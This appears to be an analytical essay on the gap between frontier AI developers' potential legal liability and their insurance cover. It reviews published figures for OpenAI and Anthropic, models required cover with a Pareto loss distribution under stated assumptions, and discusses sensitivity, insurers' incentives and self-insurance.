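The obvious starting point for sizing a mutual, a catastrophe bond or a federal backstop is the insurance gap of the companies it would protect. Nobody appears to have published that gap for a named frontier developer. Published estimates include large figures for what AI could cost and a small one for what OpenAI's insurers might pay, but no paper, institute report or forum post seems to estimate the damages one developer might owe, set its required cover and subtract the cover it holds.

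### The figures in print

The largest figures for legal liability come from insurers that specialize in AI. In October 2026 they put the biggest AI companies' potential legal liabilities at tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times. They gave no method. It is unclear whether their figure covers one company or all of them, one year or many, and what plaintiffs might demand or what courts might award.

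The difference between demands and awards could account for most of the estimated gap. Anthropic's copyright case was worth $75 billion at the highest statutory rate, but the company settled for $1.5 billion, one-fiftieth of that amount. Three such cases at the highest rate would total $225 billion, even with no accidents involving AI systems.

According to Insurance Journal (2025), the people who disagreed about OpenAI's $300 million of cover all thought it fell far short of the potential losses from a series of multibillion-dollar claims. They apparently knew something about the policies, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had a shortfall. But they did not say how large it was, and they had in mind lawsuits, many over copyright, rather than a future catastrophe.

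According to National Law Review, Anthropic warned investors of "potentially significant uninsured losses" but also gave no amount. It suggested that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic incident. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners put American property and casualty insurers' 2023 surplus at about $1.1 trillion. A $100 billion loss would use up 9 percent of that, and a loss as large as the $16 trillion estimate for the pandemic would be more than fourteen times the surplus. The same surplus also supports the industry's home, car and hurricane policies.

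Researchers give dollar amounts but do not estimate the gap between a developer's liability and its insurance. Trout and colleagues put the direct damages of an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion but do not estimate how much a developer would owe. They also outline layered coverage for such catastrophes, in which the private sector pays first and the government pays the excess, but they describe the proportions as illustrative.

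The closest thing to a published figure for required cover is $200 billion, the liability cap above which Trout saw little benefit. He also wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay by itself, so required cover depends on the developer's wealth as well as its risk. A $200 billion cap is ten times what a developer with $20 billion can pay. If the developer's cash grows to $150 billion, the same cap is only a third more than it can pay, even if its models are no more dangerous.

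Reti and Weil's estimate for catastrophe bonds, in AI Frontiers, is the only one whose inputs are all published. They consider payments of $10 million a year per developer plausible because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Payments at that level from five developers would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, or $70 million to $100 million per developer. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed expected loss of 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, the same payments would support $714 million to $1 billion of bonds. Because Reti and Weil start from what developers might pay, they estimate how much cover could exist, not how much victims would need.

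| Published figure | Harm and its value | Legal share | Required cover | Actual cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI insurers' statement, 2026 | Not specified | Not separated out; the total is for legal liabilities | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's reported cover, 2025 | Multibillion-dollar lawsuits | None | None | Up to $300 million, disputed | "Far short", no amount |
| Anthropic's filing, 2026 | Catastrophic incident, no value | None | None | None | "Potentially significant", no amount |
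| Catastrophe scenario, 2026 | About $100 billion of direct damages | None | None | None | None |
| Liability cap, 2024 | Catastrophic events, no value | All damages up to the cap | Up to $200 billion, if it equals the cap | None | None |
| Catastrophe bonds, 2026 | Expected loss of 2 percent a year | None | None | $350 million to $500 million, hypothetical | None |

### Dividing $300 million by a catastrophe

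A tempting shortcut is to divide OpenAI's reported cover by one of the large amounts.

| Amount | What it measures | $300 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Direct damages from an AI catastrophe | 0.3% |
| $200 billion | A proposed ceiling on liability | 0.15% |
| $16 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | About 0.002% |

None of these shares is an adequacy ratio. The $100 billion and the $16 trillion are economy-wide losses, and nobody knows how much of them a court would order a developer to pay. Trout mentions the $16 trillion only to give a sense of scale, and courts would award little for more than half of it. The $200 billion is a legal amount, but no regulator requires it.

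The $300 million is just as doubtful, because it is disputed and the policies might not cover the accident. Bloomberg Law describes AI policies that exclude "black-box" systems, meaning systems the buyer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what a model does, so a frontier developer whose policy has that exclusion might have no usable coverage for its main product.

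Correcting the shortcut can raise or lower the result. If the developer owed an assumed 20 percent of the $100 billion, the $300 million limit would cover 1.5 percent of its $20 billion liability. If only 22.5 percent of the limit were usable, as in the hospital example, the insurers would pay $67.5 million, or 0.34 percent of that liability. This is close to the original 0.3 percent only because the two corrections nearly cancel out.

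The shortcut does give a useful break-even point. After a $100 billion catastrophe, $300 million would cover a developer's whole liability only if the developer owed no more than 0.3 percent of the harm. In the blackout example, it owed almost 9 percent. Courts could find that a developer owed so little if the victims could not prove that it had a duty to them or caused their losses.

### Changing one assumption at a time

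Calculating an adequacy ratio based on a percentile standard requires a probability distribution of possible losses. The calculation here uses the two published amounts, and all its other inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Base value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the catastrophe | $100 billion | Published, without a derivation |
| Stated cover | $300 million | Reported for OpenAI in 2025, disputed |
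| Yearly chance of harm above $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Tail index | 1.3 | Assumed |
| Legal share | 20% | Assumed |
| Standard | 1-in-200 year | Assumed, borrowed from European rules for insurers |
| Usable part of the cover | All of it | Assumed |

The calculation also assumes that losses follow a Pareto distribution. Together, these assumptions imply that one developer's models have a 4 percent chance each year of causing more than $1 billion of harm, and a 0.2 percent chance of causing more than $10 billion. If those chances are too high or too low, the result will be too.

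Let *s* be the legal share, *P* the yearly chance of harm above $100 billion, *q* the yearly chance of exceeding the cover that the standard tolerates, and *a* the tail index. Then:

required cover = *s* × $100 billion × (*P* / *q*)^(1 / *a*)

In the base case, *P* / *q* is 0.02 and the 1-in-200-year harm is $4.9 billion. The developer would owe a fifth of that, so its required cover is $0.99 billion. The adequacy ratio is 30 percent, a hundred times the 0.3 percent from the shortcut. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at their base values.

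| Changed assumption | Required cover ($bn) | Adequacy ratio | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 0.99 | 30% | 0.69 |
| Standard of 1 in 100 years | 0.58 | 52% | 0.28 |
| Standard of 1 in 10,000 years | 20.0 | 1.5% | 19.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of harm above $100 billion | 0.17 | 179% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of harm above $100 billion | 5.80 | 5.2% | 5.50 |
| Tail index of 1.1 | 0.57 | 53% | 0.27 |
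| Tail index of 1.5 | 1.47 | 20% | 1.17 |
| Legal share of 5% | 0.25 | 122% | 0 |
| Legal share of 50% | 2.47 | 12% | 2.17 |
| No usable cover | 0.99 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Usable cover of $500 million | 0.99 | 51% | 0.49 |

The standard affects the gap most. Tightening it from 1 in 100 years to 1 in 10,000 years multiplies required cover by 35 and raises the gap from $0.28 billion to $19.7 billion. The chance of a $100 billion catastrophe has the same proportional effect on required cover, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *P* to *q*. A legislature can set the standard by law, but experts could disagree about the probability for decades.

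The standard ranks first partly because its range in the table is wider. It varies a hundredfold, since people could reasonably choose very different standards, while the legal share varies only tenfold. If each changes by a factor of two from the base case, the legal share matters more. Doubling it adds $0.99 billion to the gap, while doubling the strictness of the standard adds $0.69 billion. Doubling usable cover removes $0.3 billion.

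Here, a tail index of 1.1 requires less cover than an index of 1.5, even though a lower index means a heavier tail, which usually requires more. This happens because the curve has to pass through the $100 billion point, so a heavier tail means fewer losses below that point and more above it. At a 1-in-10,000-year standard, the index makes no difference. At a 1-in-100,000-year standard, lowering the index from 1.5 to 1.1 raises required cover from $93 billion to $162 billion.

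Extra insurance also removes a smaller share of the gap when the tail is heavier. Raising cover from $300 million to $20 billion would remove 88 percent of the expected uninsured liability if the tail index is 1.5, but only 34 percent if it is 1.1.

Usable cover affects the gap least under a strict standard. If required cover is $20 billion, it makes little difference whether insurers pay nothing or $500 million. Usable cover is also the easiest input to check, since the developer and its insurers already have the policies.

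Changing every assumption at once gives a much wider range. The gap is zero with the most lenient values in the table and about $406 billion with the harshest (a 1-in-10,000-year standard, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe, an index of 1.1, a legal share of 50 percent and no usable cover). The AI insurers' figure of "hundreds of billions" falls within this range, but the range also includes no gap.

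### Estimates from people who sell insurance

Much of the evidence for a large gap comes from companies that would profit from closing it, such as the AI insurer Testudo. Trout and colleagues' report has 37 authors, of whom four work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and another ten work for other insurers or brokers.

The report also lists one employee each from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would pay for the insurance, as co-authors, with a note that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. Trout says he completed the research behind his January 2026 article before joining the company, and that it did not fund the work. These facts help his credibility, but the derivation of the $100 billion is still missing.

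Anthropic, which buys insurance rather than selling it, gave investors a similar warning, though companies have legal reasons to make such warnings broad. Insurance sellers can exaggerate the risk only so far. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both have ties to the Lloyd's market, where an insurer that describes the risk as unlimited will have trouble raising capital.

Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown. According to PYMNTS, Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replied that legal liability had held back AI use at larger companies, which cannot adopt it until they know someone has quantified and managed the risk. His reply explains well why businesses want insurance, but it does not show that a frontier developer's gap is large. The critics did not offer a smaller estimate either.

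Payments so far support the critics. The largest known settlement, Anthropic's $1.5 billion, was not for an AI accident. However, the absence of large accident payments is weak evidence about rare accidents. In the base case, damages exceed $300 million in about 2.4 percent of years, so even a developer with an adequacy ratio of only 30 percent would have a 79 percent chance of going ten years without exceeding its cover.

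### Developers that would rather pay for themselves

A rich company may reasonably decide not to buy billions of dollars' worth of expensive insurance. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already use captive insurers, and Hindustan Times reports that the biggest developers could pay many liabilities themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read Anthropic's filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

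If that reading is right, the November share offering added another $100 billion, and revenue covered Anthropic's other costs, the company could pay the $70.7 billion due on its commitments by September 2027 and have about $160 billion left. The offering alone would leave $29 billion. With $160 billion, Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment eight times over, so a $19.7 billion insurance gap would not leave the victims worse off.

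Anthropic's cash is not reserved for victims. thezvi expects the company to need more computing power than it has committed to buy, and it could spend most of the money before any accident. An insurance policy, by contrast, commits the insurer to pay covered claims while it is in force. OpenAI's cash is harder to estimate. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, but not how much was left.

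Self-insurance also does not help smaller developers. Trout expects that if the largest developers rely on captive insurers, their smaller competitors will have to go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums. A startup with $1 billion in cash and $300 million of cover could not pay a $5 billion judgment, so an estimate based on Anthropic or Google would greatly understate the risk that its victims would not be fully compensated. Estimates for any developer should report the gap and the available assets separately.

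### Choosing the disaster to fit the conclusion

The size of the gap depends on how rare a disaster the developer is required to cover. If a regulator applied the space-launch threshold of 1 in 10 million to a year of the base-case developer's operations, required cover would be $4.1 trillion, almost four times the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. A 1-in-40-year standard would require only $286 million, which the $300 million would cover in full.

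This objection defeats any estimate of the gap that doesn't state its standard. It has less force if a regulator sets the standard first and applies it to every developer. If the estimated chance of a catastrophe were too high by the same factor for every developer, the dollar gaps would be wrong, but the developers' adequacy ratios would still rank them correctly.

Bloomberg Law argues that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilizational scale, but that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic. An accident that causes $5 billion of harm is a good test of this less extreme case because insurance could still make a real difference to the victims. If the developer were liable for 20 percent of the harm, it would owe $1 billion, and its insurers would pay $300 million of that.

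Another option is to drop the standard and estimate how often damages would exceed a developer's existing cover. In the base case, damages would exceed $300 million of cover about once every 43 years. This method doesn't require choosing a particular disaster, but it still requires estimating how likely disasters are. Damages would exceed the cover about once every four years if the yearly chance of harm above $100 billion is 1 in 1,000, and about once every 425 years if it is 1 in 100,000.
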